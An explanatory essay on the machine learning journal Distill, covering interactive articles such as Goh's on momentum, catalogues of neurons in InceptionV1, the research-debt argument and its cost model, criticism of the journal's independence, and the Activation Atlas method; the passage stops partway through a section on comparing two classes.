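# Distill, interactive articles and the publication of neural network catalogues

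## What is an interactive article, and what is a catalogue of a neural network?

Distill was an online scientific journal of machine learning, the field in which computer programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded it while they were researchers at Google Brain. It launched in March 2017 and has been on indefinite hiatus since July 2021. Its articles were web pages, and many had figures that readers could operate, for example by dragging a slider to change a curve. Some of the best-known articles used such figures to explain one idea. Others were closer to catalogues, listing what researchers had found inside a neural network, part by part, with a picture and a short description for each.

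An interactive article is a web article with figures that respond to the reader and carry part of the explanation. A page with a zoomable map at the top is not one if the text explains just as much without the map. In *Distill*, the post that announced the journal, Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, hoped for more than sliders. His ideal was an article that let people change a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see the result, and he thought the word "readers" insufficient for such people. The samples on the journal's front page, Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, are more modest. In one, moving the mouse over a diagram of a neural Turing machine (a network with a separate memory) shows how its attention shifts across old memory values.

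### Explorable explanations

Interactive articles are older than Distill. Notes on the tutorial site Red Blob Games trace them back through the Flash animations of the 2000s and the Java applets before those. The notes also quote a 2009 definition of the "Active Essay", a combination of prose, program fragments and live simulations, from the computer scientist Alan Kay's team. In its instructions for authors, Distill declared a special interest in "explorable explanations", a term the interface designer Bret Victor had introduced six years before the journal launched.

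*Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011) starts with a Californian ballot proposal to add $18 to the annual car registration fee and spend the money on state parks. On paper, a reader who wonders "why $18?" has no way to try another amount. In Victor's version, the reader can drag the $18 up or down, and the amounts and conclusions in the following sentences change. A second example uses a digital audio filter from a typical textbook. By dragging the filter's two parameters, the reader discovers that the textbook's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation, a fact the textbook omits.

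Victor thought that a widget explains nothing if it leaves people to work things out for themselves in a sandbox. In his view, the author has to guide the reader, and the text has to make sense to someone who never touches a control.

In *thinking about a "Explorable Explanations" workshop/conference/something*, an email about a possible gathering of people who made explorable explanations, Victor (2014) distinguished them from ordinary data visualization by the reader's ability to adjust the parameters of the simulation as well as the view of it. Ten years later, in a postscript to the original essay, he complained that the term had come to mean any article with interactive pictures. He recommended Distill by name, but observed that almost all of these articles taught, whereas he had wanted arguments in which the reader could open the author's model, change it, and use it to rebut the author.

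### One article taken apart

Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, is one of two pieces that Distill's instructions offered as models of exposition. Its subject is a standard trick in the training of neural networks. Training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, its weights w, so as to reduce a measure of error f(w). The basic method, gradient descent, takes a small step downhill again and again:

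w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here ∇f(w) is the slope of the error at the current weights, and α is the step-size. Momentum adds a short-term memory z of earlier slopes:

z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz

When β = 0, this is plain gradient descent, and as β approaches 1, earlier slopes affect the steps for longer. Gradient descent is usually compared to a man walking down a hill, and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down it. Goh objects that this comparison leaves out most of what momentum does.

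The article opens with a contour map and two settings, α at 0.02 and β at 0.99, which the reader can change. Goh then turns to the simplest interesting case, a bowl-shaped error surface that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. If λ is the steepness in one direction, each step of gradient descent with step-size α multiplies the remaining error in that direction by (1 − αλ). So the error shrinks only if αλ lies between 0 and 2, and it shrinks slowly wherever λ is small. The same step-size applies in every direction, so the steepest direction limits how large it can be.

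In the next figure, the reader can change α with a slider and see how the error shrinks in three directions, with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. When α is small, the error in the shallow direction (λ = 0.01) hardly changes. Raising α helps, but above α = 2 the error in the steep direction (λ = 1) grows. By Goh's formula, the best setting is 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. Even then, the slowest error is multiplied by 99/101 at each step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 230 steps.

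A later figure repeats the exercise with β added, which raises the limit on αλ from 2 to 2 + 2β. For the same three directions, Goh's formulas now give α ≈ 3.31 and β ≈ 0.67, with a rate of 9/11 per step, or roughly 23 steps for a hundredfold reduction in the long run. Again the best setting lies just inside the limit, which is 3.34 for that β. A reader could get all of this from the algebra, but moving the slider conveys how narrow the margin is in a way the algebra doesn't.

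Lecture slides from the University of Toronto cover the same material as Goh's article, but with fixed pictures. One slide shows the behaviour at β = 0.9, where every direction settles without oscillation, and at β = 0.999, where every direction oscillates. The next reprints Goh's plot of speed against position. The slides give a formula for the threshold between the two regimes, while Goh's version also lets the reader move between them. Goh treats each direction as a weight on a spring, with β as the amount of damping. The weight returns to rest fastest at the critical value β = (1 − √(αλ))².

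My favourite of Goh's figures shows 25 weights in a row, each coupled only to its neighbours and all starting at zero. Information can travel only one place along the row per step, so the tenth weight cannot move before step ten. The plot of the first 50 steps therefore contains a triangle of zeros, which stays the same whatever values the reader chooses for α and β. Goh builds on this to prove that no method of the same broad class can beat momentum on this problem.

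The article's map of all settings of α and β, with its distinct regions of convergence, does not need a slider and would work quite well in print. Although the article is a very good lesson, it falls short of Victor's stricter standard, because the reader can change the parameters but not the bowl-shaped surface.

### The fixed parts of the format

Goh was free to design the figures, but the journal provided much of the rest. In its template guide, Distill asked authors for a web page with one special script tag, which supplied the styling, numbered citations that expand when the mouse passes over them, and a margin column for notes and asides. For moving diagrams, Distill recommended D3, a programming library for web graphics.

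Other requirements made the page count as a publication. Each article had a DOI, the permanent identifier that lets other papers cite it, and a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse the text and diagrams with credit. Each also had its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Distill, reviews took place there too and became public along with the source when the article came out. Goh's article benefited from this process. He thanks an anonymous reviewer for finding two non-trivial errors and a reader, Osemwaro Pedro, for finding an off-by-one mistake in an equation, and the article links to every change since publication. He also thanks Carter for redesigning many of the interactive figures. So much skilled work on one idea was normal at Distill, which told authors that an article often took more than 100 hours.

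### Catalogues and their entries

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, also called units, and each neuron has an activation, a number that rises or falls with the input. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has around 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes number 447 in the layer mixed4c (4c:447 for short) as a car detector.

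A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car, that a network represents with one neuron or a combination of several. Researchers have two quick ways to find out which feature a neuron represents. The first, feature visualization, starts from noise and gradually adjusts an image until it activates the neuron strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence about what causes the neuron to activate. The second is to look at dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the neuron. They show how the neuron behaves in practice, and a mixed set of photographs can reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

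The weights provide a third kind of evidence. A neuron in mixed4c adds up the activations of neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight that varies with position in the image. Olah and colleagues report that 4c:447 responds to wheels (detected by unit 4b:373) at the bottom of its field of view and windows (detected by 4b:237) at the top. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) confirms this layout with a grid of small pictures, one for each position, in which window features appear above wheel features. It compares feature visualizations to automatic variable names, like those a programmer assigns when trying to reconstruct a program from its machine code.

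This third kind matters because a page of car photographs isn't enough to distinguish a car detector from a wheel detector. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the layer that contains the car detector also contains many wheel detectors, and photographs of cars would activate those too. The connection to windows can distinguish them, provided that 4b:237 really does detect windows, which is a separate claim with its own evidence. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments for another group of neurons, the curve detectors, but only a short passage on the car detector.

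"4c:447 detects cars" is a small claim that depends on other small claims. A catalogue-style finding combines a few hundred such claims into entries that each describe one part of a network, where an ordinary paper would have one claim. The simplest version is a table. A page from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists 49 of the 384 units in one layer of a network as matching 17 concepts. Unit 332 is labelled "car" with a score of 0.05, unit 364 is labelled "wheel" with 0.04, and a long run of units are all labelled "grid". The score measures how far the region where the unit is active overlaps the region that people marked as the object, with 1 for a perfect match. Visitors can sort by label, score or unit number. The page contains no argument, and the other 335 units aren't included in the count.

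### Why one neuron per entry is not enough

Some neurons don't fit a single description. One example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some quality shared by cats and cars could explain this and concluded that none did. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are a particular problem for explanations like the one for 4c:447, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

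Neuron 4c:447 detects cars, but the layer after mixed4c has no dedicated car neuron. Its car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The overlap works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, since later layers can then tell them apart. It also relies on the fact that a space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so.

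Polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several patterns, is something researchers observe, and superposition is one proposed reason for it. The two terms are easy to confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites a study of a small language model in which the neurons examined responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each, so polysemanticity isn't limited to models that process images.

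If superposition is right, a catalogue of neurons has the wrong entries, and researchers need a list of features. The sparse autoencoder is their main tool for making one. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few active features out of a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed combination of neurons, and nearly all of the f are zero for any input. Applied to the layer after mixed4c, the method should gather the scattered car feature back into a single entry. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a variant of the method to this part of InceptionV1 and reports features that progress from animal parts in specific positions, to animal parts in general, to specific animals. Dead features, which are entries in the list that never become active, are a practical nuisance.

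Catalogue entries still look much like the earlier ones, whichever network they describe. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of them, the entry for one feature of a language model includes the description "references to vehicle parts and features", a list of the words the feature promotes most strongly (wheels, wheel, rims) and how often it is active (0.144% of the time).

### An article about one idea, and a list of ten thousand

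Distill published both interactive articles and catalogues of neural networks. Its index lists Goh's article on momentum and an introduction to Gaussian processes, along with a collection called Circuits, which opens with *Zoom In*. In its one-line description of Circuits, Distill asks what researchers could learn by investing heavily in reverse engineering a single network.

Readers interact differently with an interactive article and a catalogue. In Goh's article they change α and β, which are terms in the claim itself, and Goh designed the slider so that every position bears on the same point. In a catalogue they mostly select entries, such as 4c:447 and then 4b:373. In the terms of Victor's 2014 email, this is adjusting the view, and the network does not change. It is also harder to guide readers through a catalogue. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, explains the car detector in a few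 sentences, but the web copy links the unit numbers to pages of a separate "weight explorer", as the links in a course copy show. Victor had specifically praised his own examples for not sending the reader to a separate interactive place.

Careful authors can spend 100 hours on an article that explains momentum. Cataloguing InceptionV1 at even one hour per neuron would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person, and InceptionV1 is a small network by later standards. Catalogue authors therefore have to automate most entries, group them, or give them little detail. A format made to explain single ideas may not suit lists of thousands of parts.

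## What is research debt, and why did it lead to a new journal?

Two days after Distill's launch, its founders Olah and Carter (2017) published *Research Debt*, which justified spending more than 100 hours writing an article. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each newcomer struggles through the work of earlier researchers, then adds a few stones at the top, which makes the climb slightly longer for the next person. Mathematics now has so many steep peaks that nobody can climb them all. Researchers tend to treat the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter think much of it is avoidable, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could serve as staircases.

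The word "debt" comes from software, where programmers take on technical debt when they write code that is quick to produce but causes trouble later. Research debt is the undone work of digesting and explaining results, which accumulates as researchers move on to the next paper.

### Four kinds of debt

Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The simplest is poor exposition, where nobody has explained an important idea well and every reader has to struggle with a bad explanation. The second is undigested ideas. Most ideas start out rough and become far easier once somebody finds the right analogy or the right way to talk about them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, since a field often gets stuck with the first formalism anybody developed. Their examples are electric charge, where an object with extra electrons counts as negative, and π, which they consider the wrong constant.

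The last form is noise, which Olah and Carter think is the main way experts experience research debt. They compare being a researcher to standing in the middle of a construction site, with countless papers competing for attention. The researcher wants a one-sentence explanation of many of these papers but has to struggle through the text to get it. Authors add to the noise by seeking everyone's attention, since that is the easiest way to reach the few people who would care, and institutions add to it by rewarding people who publish a lot.

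Better writing can fix poor exposition, but it helps much less with undigested ideas and bad notation, which need further work on the ideas themselves. Sometimes a few people have done that work but never published it, often because no journal would take it. Olah and Carter also think research debt is hard to notice, because people are so used to mediocre explanations that they see an excellent one as a miracle, when it might be a sign that everyone could do better.

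### Interpretive labour

Olah and Carter use the term interpretive labour for the effort of understanding an idea, which the explainer and the audience can divide in different ways. The term comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, and it reached them partly through Elizabeth Van Nostrand's post *Interpretive Labor* (2015) on the blog Aceso Under Glass. Van Nostrand was writing about sensitive conversations. Her examples include straining to follow an accent and remembering that a friend who is always late grew up in a culture that doesn't prize punctuality.

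In a conversation, the two sides can split the work fairly evenly. A paper has one explanation and many readers, so the author pays once and each reader pays separately. Olah and Carter turn this into a small cost model in a footnote. Suppose that N people all want to understand each other's work. Each spends a hours explaining their own idea and b hours understanding each of the other N − 1 ideas, so the cost per person is

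a + b(N − 1)

The footnote gives the rougher form O(a + bN), meaning the effort grows in proportion to a + bN. A larger a should lead to a smaller b.

Olah and Carter give no values for a and b, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Take a group of 100 people who write quickly (a = 10 hours) and therefore read slowly (b = 5 hours). Each person spends 10 + 99 × 5 = 505 hours. If everyone instead spends 40 hours on writing, and this cuts the reading time to 2 hours, each person spends 40 + 99 × 2 = 238 hours. Everyone writes for four times as long and the total falls by more than half. The result depends heavily on the size of the group:

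| People in the group | Hours per person, quick writing (a = 10, b = 5) | Hours per person, careful writing (a = 40, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 48 |
| 11 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 505 | 238 |

Five collaborators are better off with rough notes, and at eleven people it makes no difference.

Olah and Carter use the same reasoning to explain why researchers specialize. Each new member of a field adds to everyone else's reading, and at some size people can no longer keep up, so they follow a narrower area. How large a field can grow without splitting therefore depends on how well its members explain their work. In the example, a person with 505 hours to spare can keep up with 99 colleagues who write quickly, or with 232 who write carefully. This surely explains some specialization, though people also specialize because skills take years to acquire and because they like some problems more than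 others. Olah and Carter don't try to measure how much specialization is due to the time reading takes.

### When does extra explaining pay?

A simple break-even rule follows from the model. Extra explaining pays when

number of readers × time saved per reader > extra time spent explaining

In the example, careful writing takes 30 extra hours and saves each reader 3, so it saves time overall once there are more than ten readers. Olah and Carter had a much larger audience in mind. They report that over 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total.

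The rule also seems to favor Distill. *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reported that an editor's help could add 20 to 80 hours to the author's 100, for a total of up to 180 hours. According to Distill, tens of thousands of people read its articles. With 10,000 readers, an article makes up for all 180 hours if it saves each of them 65 seconds.

But the model assumes readers who want to understand the work and would otherwise have struggled through something worse, while a web counter includes visitors who leave after half a minute and save no time. Some Distill articles came with notebooks, which are web pages where readers can rerun the article's code. Distill reported that more than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who viewed those articles. If only 3% of visitors study an article closely, 10,000 visitors include 300 serious readers, and each of them has to save 36 minutes.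 This still seems plausible for an article like Goh's on momentum, but it is not a trivial requirement.

The blog example also relies on adding up seconds saved by different readers, which is doubtful, because a hundred thousand people with one extra second each cannot do what one person can do in 30 hours. The argument is much stronger for a research group whose members each save whole hours.

Most research has few readers. In a later editorial, the journal's editors contrasted the occasional paper of wide public interest with the thousands read by only a handful of researchers (Distill, 2021). If a paper has five readers and better writing would save each of them three hours, the improvement justifies at most 15 extra hours of work. Authors also have to decide how much work to do before they know how many readers they will have. Olah and Carter partly allow for this. They consider it natural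 for a young idea to go through a stage of debt, like an early prototype in engineering, and object only when researchers abandon it there.

The remaining assumption is that better explanation cuts reading time. *Research Debt* contains almost no measurement of this, and its only figure is the readership of Olah's blog. Hours may also be the wrong unit, because a clear article attracts people who would never have opened the original paper, so the total time spent reading about the idea can go up. That would be a loss in the cost model, even though more people understand the idea.

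These doubts don't change the basic asymmetry between one writer and many readers. Suppose one of the 100 quick writers switches to careful writing. She now spends 535 hours instead of 505, while her 99 colleagues save three hours each. The group gains 267 hours overall, but she loses 30. The comparison with debt is a little misleading here, because a borrower repays her own loan, while a quick writer leaves the extra work to her readers. Pollution might be a closer analogy. Unless somebody rewards her for the extra work, she has a good reason to go on writing quickly, even if she accepts the arithmetic.

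### Why explaining can change the idea

Olah and Carter think good explanations often transform an idea, whereas the cost model treats the idea as the same however well it is explained. They describe notations, abstractions and visualizations as the user interface of an idea. An idea's inventor uses that interface too, because part of thinking is a conversation with oneself. Someone who cannot explain an idea well often does not understand it as well as they could.

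The journal's editors later gave Goh's article as an example, writing that he discovered gaps in his own thinking when he turned his mental picture of momentum into a working diagram. Momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues (the different steepnesses, λ, of the bowl-shaped surface) in ways he had not expected. This is one anecdote from interested parties, but if it is typical, the careful writer in the group of 100 gets a better idea in return for her 30 hours.

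Olah and Carter say that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. If a discovery and its explanation each take 1,000 hours, and the explanation saves each reader three hours, it needs 334 readers to save more time than it took to produce. They doubt that one person could clear a field's research debt by writing a textbook, because that person would have too little energy for each idea. They also don't think researchers can hand the work of explaining to people with less expertise.

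Lucy Keer, who had written a physics thesis and then wanted to leave academia, was more optimistic about how much work explaining takes. In *Research debt, double distilled*, a June 2017 response on her blog Drossbucket, she agreed that excellent explainers are probably rare. But she thought it was very easy to improve on existing explanations, and that anybody with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic could help by putting them online. The two views are compatible if the first hours of explaining save readers the most time and later hours save less. In that case the rule favours many modest explanations over a few superb ones, roughly the opposite of what Distill went on to publish.

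Olah and Carter thought that few researchers explain results, valuable as that is, mainly because it isn't worth their while to divert energy from new ones. They also considered the cynical explanation that obscure writing makes dull work look difficult and slows down competitors, but judged from their own experience that most good researchers don't care much about such things. Many people would like to specialize in research distillation, the work of digesting and explaining results, but find no career path, few places to learn and few role models. Olah said that he had benefited from informal support for such work, but he considered that support too unreliable to build a career on. Keer similarly described distillers as people who go over the same ground again and again because they want to understand it, and who soon disappear where only new results earn rewards.

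### From the essay to a journal

The obvious remedy is to give explanations academic credit. In *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) announced a research journal, prizes for outstanding work and tools for making interactive articles. They wrote that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none devoted to this kind of work, partly because the traditional ones could not publish interactive figures. Without a venue, many significant contributions did not count as "real academic contributions" and their authors could not get academic support.

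Distill described on its front page how researchers got round the problem. Somebody who had made an unusual piece of work, such as an interactive tool, would write a conventional "proxy paper" about it in order to earn credit, which multiplied the effort. The founders' theory was that a proper journal would make the proxy unnecessary. An author could put the explanation itself on a CV, and a committee that counts publications would count it. (The editors gave up this theory in 2021.)

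The theory explains why such an unconventional journal followed conventional formalities so carefully. Nielsen stressed that Distill had an ISSN, the serial number of a periodical, and belonged to CrossRef, which registers DOIs. Its articles would appear in Google Scholar's search results, which would help authors receive credit. Distill also insisted on being the primary publication. It considered only articles substantially different from anything formally published elsewhere, and it did not want to be seen as a home for blog posts that accompany papers. An author with a conference paper could not send in a more readable version of it. The policy made sense for a journal that wanted recognition, but it turned away some of the people best placed to reduce the research debt from their own results.

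Distill's founders announced the journal in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research organization set up by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The journal's steering committee included Nielsen from YC Research, Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, *Distill*, 2017) and Shakir Mohamed from DeepMind (Mohamed and King, *Distill: Communicating the science of machine learning*, 2017).

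The prize was a second way to reward explainers. Each award was to be worth $10,000. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the Google engineer Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided an initial $125,000, enough for twelve awards. According to Distill, the prize was legally separate from the journal, and work published there got no preference. People could nominate others but not themselves. The committee planned to choose winners every year from 2018, ideally by the end of February.

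Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the Distill prize had more to do with AI safety than with teaching. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives two main reasons for the $25,000 grant. Open Philanthropy hoped that a culture of deeply understanding machine learning systems would reduce the chance of undesirable side effects, and that the prize would introduce the organization to researchers who think and write clearly and who might also be more open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI. Its staff estimated a 60% chance that somebody would have run the prize equally well without the grant, a 30% chance that somebody would have run it less well, and a 10% chance that it would not have happened at all.

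### "Has Google become a journal publisher?"

In June 2018, fifteen months after Distill's launch, the publishing executive Kent Anderson attacked it in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded. He suggested that Distill was really Google's house journal, and he was tempted to write it off as a corporate vanity project.

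Anderson's evidence was mostly a count of authors. Distill had published ten pieces by then: seven papers, two commentaries and one visualization. Of their 26 authors, 21 worked for Google, 16 of them at Google Brain. Anderson added that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal, but he was counting names on articles, so those 12 were only three people. He counted Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once, although Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his paper came out. Even so, Olah had co-written six of the ten pieces in a journal that he edited.

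This matters more for Distill than it would for a blog. A reader can judge an explanation of momentum without knowing who approved it, but a hiring committee deciding whether to count the article relies on the journal's judgement, and has less reason to do so if the editors and the authors are largely the same people. Since the founders wanted a journal for the credit, Anderson's numbers were a problem for their theory even if every article was excellent.

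Anderson also doubted that Distill was independent. Carter and Olah had called it "an independent organization", but he found no sign that either Distill or its formal publisher, the Distill Working Group, existed as a legal entity. He also noted that Google owned the web domain. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes the Working Group only as machine learning researchers based mainly around San Francisco. Anderson emailed the editors and an adviser but got no answer.

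His explanation for the silence is less convincing. He speculated that Google was keeping its distance because acknowledging the journal might legally make it a media company, with a publisher's liabilities, but he had no direct evidence. Distill offered a simpler reason for not carrying a company's name. It presented itself as a neutral platform for joint work, because outside contributors to a personal website may get less credit than the site's owner. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had long published house journals, Anderson replied that those had at least carried the company's name.

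Anderson did like some things about Distill, above all its public peer review on GitHub. He advised Distill to separate from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management. On downes.ca, the education writer Stephen Downes replied that the Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Downes thought Anderson's real problem was that people already took Distill seriously without those changes.

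Two months later the editors reported that, by August 2018, Distill had had more than a million unique readers and its papers had an average of 23 citations each. That average put it among the top 2% of journals, though the editors conceded that the comparison was unfair to journals that publish more than a dozen papers. The citations are some evidence that researchers treated the articles as real contributions, but they don't show that universities would count the articles when hiring.

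The editors largely accepted the diagnosis about conflicts of interest. They attributed the problem to a small community in which authors and editors knew each other, and they planned to recruit more editors and find a better way to appoint independent ones for individual articles. They also worried that their high standards might lead authors to hold back early results, a drawback that the break-even rule leaves out.

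The prize was late too. Distill had received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that it had no good process for judging, and the editors blamed part of the delay on their own perfectionism. They now hoped to announce the winners by Thanksgiving.

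## How did the Activation Atlas show a whole layer of a network in one figure?

In March 2019, Distill published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues), which presented the Activation Atlas, a zoomable map of one layer of InceptionV1 at a time. Each spot on the map holds a small computer-generated picture of something the layer responds to. In the map of the layer mixed4c, animal heads fill one region, water another, and printed text a third. Both of the journal's founders were among the article's five authors, so Phillip Isola served as acting editor.

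### Why pictures of single neurons weren't enough

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already covered all of InceptionV1 by printing one feature visualization per neuron. Carter and colleagues object to using this approach as an overview of a layer because the network rarely uses a neuron in isolation. They compare neurons to letters of the alphabet, which are much less informative to a learner of English than common words are.

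*Feature Visualization* had also made pictures of combinations of neurons. It treated a layer's activations as a point in space, with one coordinate for each neuron. Two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 give the point (3, 1), and a layer with 512 neurons gives a point with 512 coordinates. The point's direction from the origin gives the proportions of the mixture, and its distance gives the strength. Adding the direction of a "black and white" neuron to that of a "mosaic" neuron produced a picture of a black and white mosaic.

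It was difficult to decide which combinations of neurons to draw. Even if each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, the number of combinations would have 155 digits. Random combinations, or directions, often gave pictures that people could interpret, but less often than single neurons did. The 2017 article reported having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used the combinations of neurons that a real photograph activates. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so each patch has its own list of activations, one number per neuron. For each patch, the team generated a picture that would produce a similar list, and arranged the pictures in a grid. For a photograph of a labrador, the grid shows where the network detects something like a floppy ear.

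This avoids the choice of directions, but it covers only one photograph. The 2018 article also sorted the neurons into a few groups that were active together, and those groups had to be recomputed for every image. Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of the whole layer rather than a closer look at individual images. They combined the pictures from 2018 with an older idea from Andrej Karpathy, who had arranged a collection of photographs so that those with similar activations were near each other.

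### From a million photographs to a map

The method has five steps:

1. Carter and colleagues took one million random images from the training set of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that InceptionV1 learned from, and ran them through the network as far as the chosen layer.
2. From each image they kept the list of activations at one random position, avoiding the edges.
3. They fed the million lists to UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional data on a flat plane and tries to keep similar items close together.
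4. They drew a grid over the plane and averaged all the lists that fell within each cell.
5. For each average, they generated a feature visualization and placed it in the cell. They could also scale the picture to show how many activations the cell contained.

The fifth step needed a change to the usual procedure. Feature visualization normally adjusts an image to maximize h·v, where v is the target direction and h is the list of activations that the image produces. This product grows when h turns towards v, but it also grows when h merely gets longer. The Atlas uses this instead:

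(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula equals h·v times the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is 1 when h and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that v has length 1. One image produces an h of length 10 at 60 degrees to v, and another produces an h of length 4 that points exactly along v. The ordinary objective gives the first image 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second 4, so it prefers the image that matches the combination badly. With n = 1, the scores become 2.5 and 4, so the objective prefers the better match. Activation Atlas also reports that the pictures improved when the activations were "whitened", or rescaled to vary equally in all directions, though the reason was not fully understood.

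Each cell also carries the name of the class that it supports most. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 classes, and gives each class a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The attribution of a list of activations h to class c is

h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The Activation Atlas calculates attribution to a class by multiplying each neuron's activation by the rate at which the class score rises as that neuron becomes more active, then adding the results. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and their rates for "lemon" are 0.5 and −0.2, the attribution to "lemon" is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A cell's attribution is the average over all the activations in it.

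The reliability of the class names depends on the layer. The class scores depend linearly on the activations of mixed5b, the last layer before the output, so the formula is a fair measure there. For earlier layers it is only an approximation, because the effect of a patch depends on the rest of the image. Carter and colleagues describe the top classes in early layers as fairly arbitrary, and the labels in mixed4c, the layer they discuss most, as sometimes chaotic. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already acknowledged that recent work found many attribution methods unreliable, but it considered attribution between adjacent layers sound.

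### How fine should the grid be?

The grid size determines how many activations each picture summarizes. With one million activations, each cell averages together about 2,500 activations on a 20 by 20 grid and about 100 on a 100 by 100 grid. "Activation Atlas" reports that a sample of 100,000 was often sufficient, which divides these figures by ten.

| Grid | Pictures | Activations per cell, 1,000,000 sampled | Activations per cell, 100,000 sampled |
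|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 400 | 40 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

These are averages over the whole plane. UMAP leaves parts of it empty, so the occupied cells hold more.

A coarse grid is quick to read but can hide rare combinations of neurons. A combination that occurs in one patch out of 100,000 appears about ten times in the sample. If all ten patches land in the same cell, they make up 0.4% of the mixture in an average cell of the coarse grid, which is too little to see, and 10% in the fine grid. But the fine grid has 25 times as many pictures, and each one needs its own optimization. At the 2,560 steps per image that *Feature Visualization* used, 400 pictures take about a million steps and 10,000 take nearly 26 million.

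Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram. In some of their figures, the grid becomes finer as the reader zooms in, so each picture splits into more specific ones. This is a good use of interaction, since a printed page would have to use a single grid.

*Activation Atlas* also tried grouping the activations directly with standard clustering algorithms, including k-means. In theory this is sounder, because the centre of a k-means cluster lies close to activations that the network produces, whereas the average of a grid cell might not. The paper rejected clustering because the pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret, and because a grid makes zooming easy. But a method that produces clearer pictures does not necessarily describe the network better, and other researchers later had to test whether such pictures inform people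 at all.

### Reading the map

The article includes a guided tour of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. Moving down from the animal heads, readers see fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and water. Fruit appears in another area, sorted mostly by colour. The tour gives readers the guidance that Victor thought a sandbox lacked, and it points out details they might otherwise miss.

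Some of these details are about the data as much as the network. ImageNet has very few classes for people, yet people take up a whole region of the map, with attributions to objects they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Their skin colour is rather uniform, which "Activation Atlas" suggests may reflect the training photographs. In the water region, "hippopotamus" is mixed in with "starfish" and "stingray", so this layer hardly distinguishes lakes from oceans.

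Readers could also switch between layers. In layer mixed4c, sand and water are separate regions that both support the class "sandbar", and by mixed5b they have merged into one picture. The pictures that support "cabbage" show vague textures in mixed3b, generic leaves in mixed4c, and cabbages in mixed5b.

A third control filtered the map by class, fading out every cell that contributed little to the chosen one. For "fireboat", layer mixed4d shows three clusters, for windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and "Activation Atlas" points to buildings and water in the background as an easy way to tell the two apart. Readers could do the same for many other classes, and could also see which cells count against a class.

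A further variant, the class activation atlas, keeps only what supports a given class and arranges it in a new layout. Carter (2019) shows several examples in a Google blog post. The atlas for "ibex" contains horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides where an ibex might live. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's own blossoms.

As in other catalogues, these controls change only the view. Readers could also use the notebooks published with the article to compare any two classes and look for mistakes that the authors had not found.

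### The baseball and the shark

The most useful view in the article compares two classes. Its horizontal axis is the difference between a cell's attributions to the two classes, so left and right have a definite meaning, unlike in the main map. Only the vertical axis comes from t-SNE, which, like UMAP, groups similar activations.

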